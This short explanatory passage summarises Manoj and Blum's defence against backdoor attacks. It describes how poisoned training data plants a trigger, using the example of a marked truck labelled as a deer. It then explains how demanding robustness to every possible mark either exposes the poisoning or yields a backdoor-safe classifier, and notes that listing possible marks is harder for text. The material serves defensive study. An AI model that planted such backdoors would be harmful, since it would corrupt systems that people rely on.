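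A backdoor attack corrupts the training data to create a weakness and then alters inputs to exploit it. Manoj and Blum show that, under certain assumptions, a defence against altered inputs can also reveal corrupted training data. The learner looks for a classifier that labels every training example correctly and keeps the same label under every mark an attacker might add. With enough poisoned examples in the training set, no such classifier exists, because a marked truck labelled as a deer conflicts with the requirement that ordinary trucks keep their label when marked. If the learner finds such a classifier, the classifier is safe from the backdoor. The method requires a list of the possible marks, which is feasible for small changes to a picture but much harder for phrases in a text.
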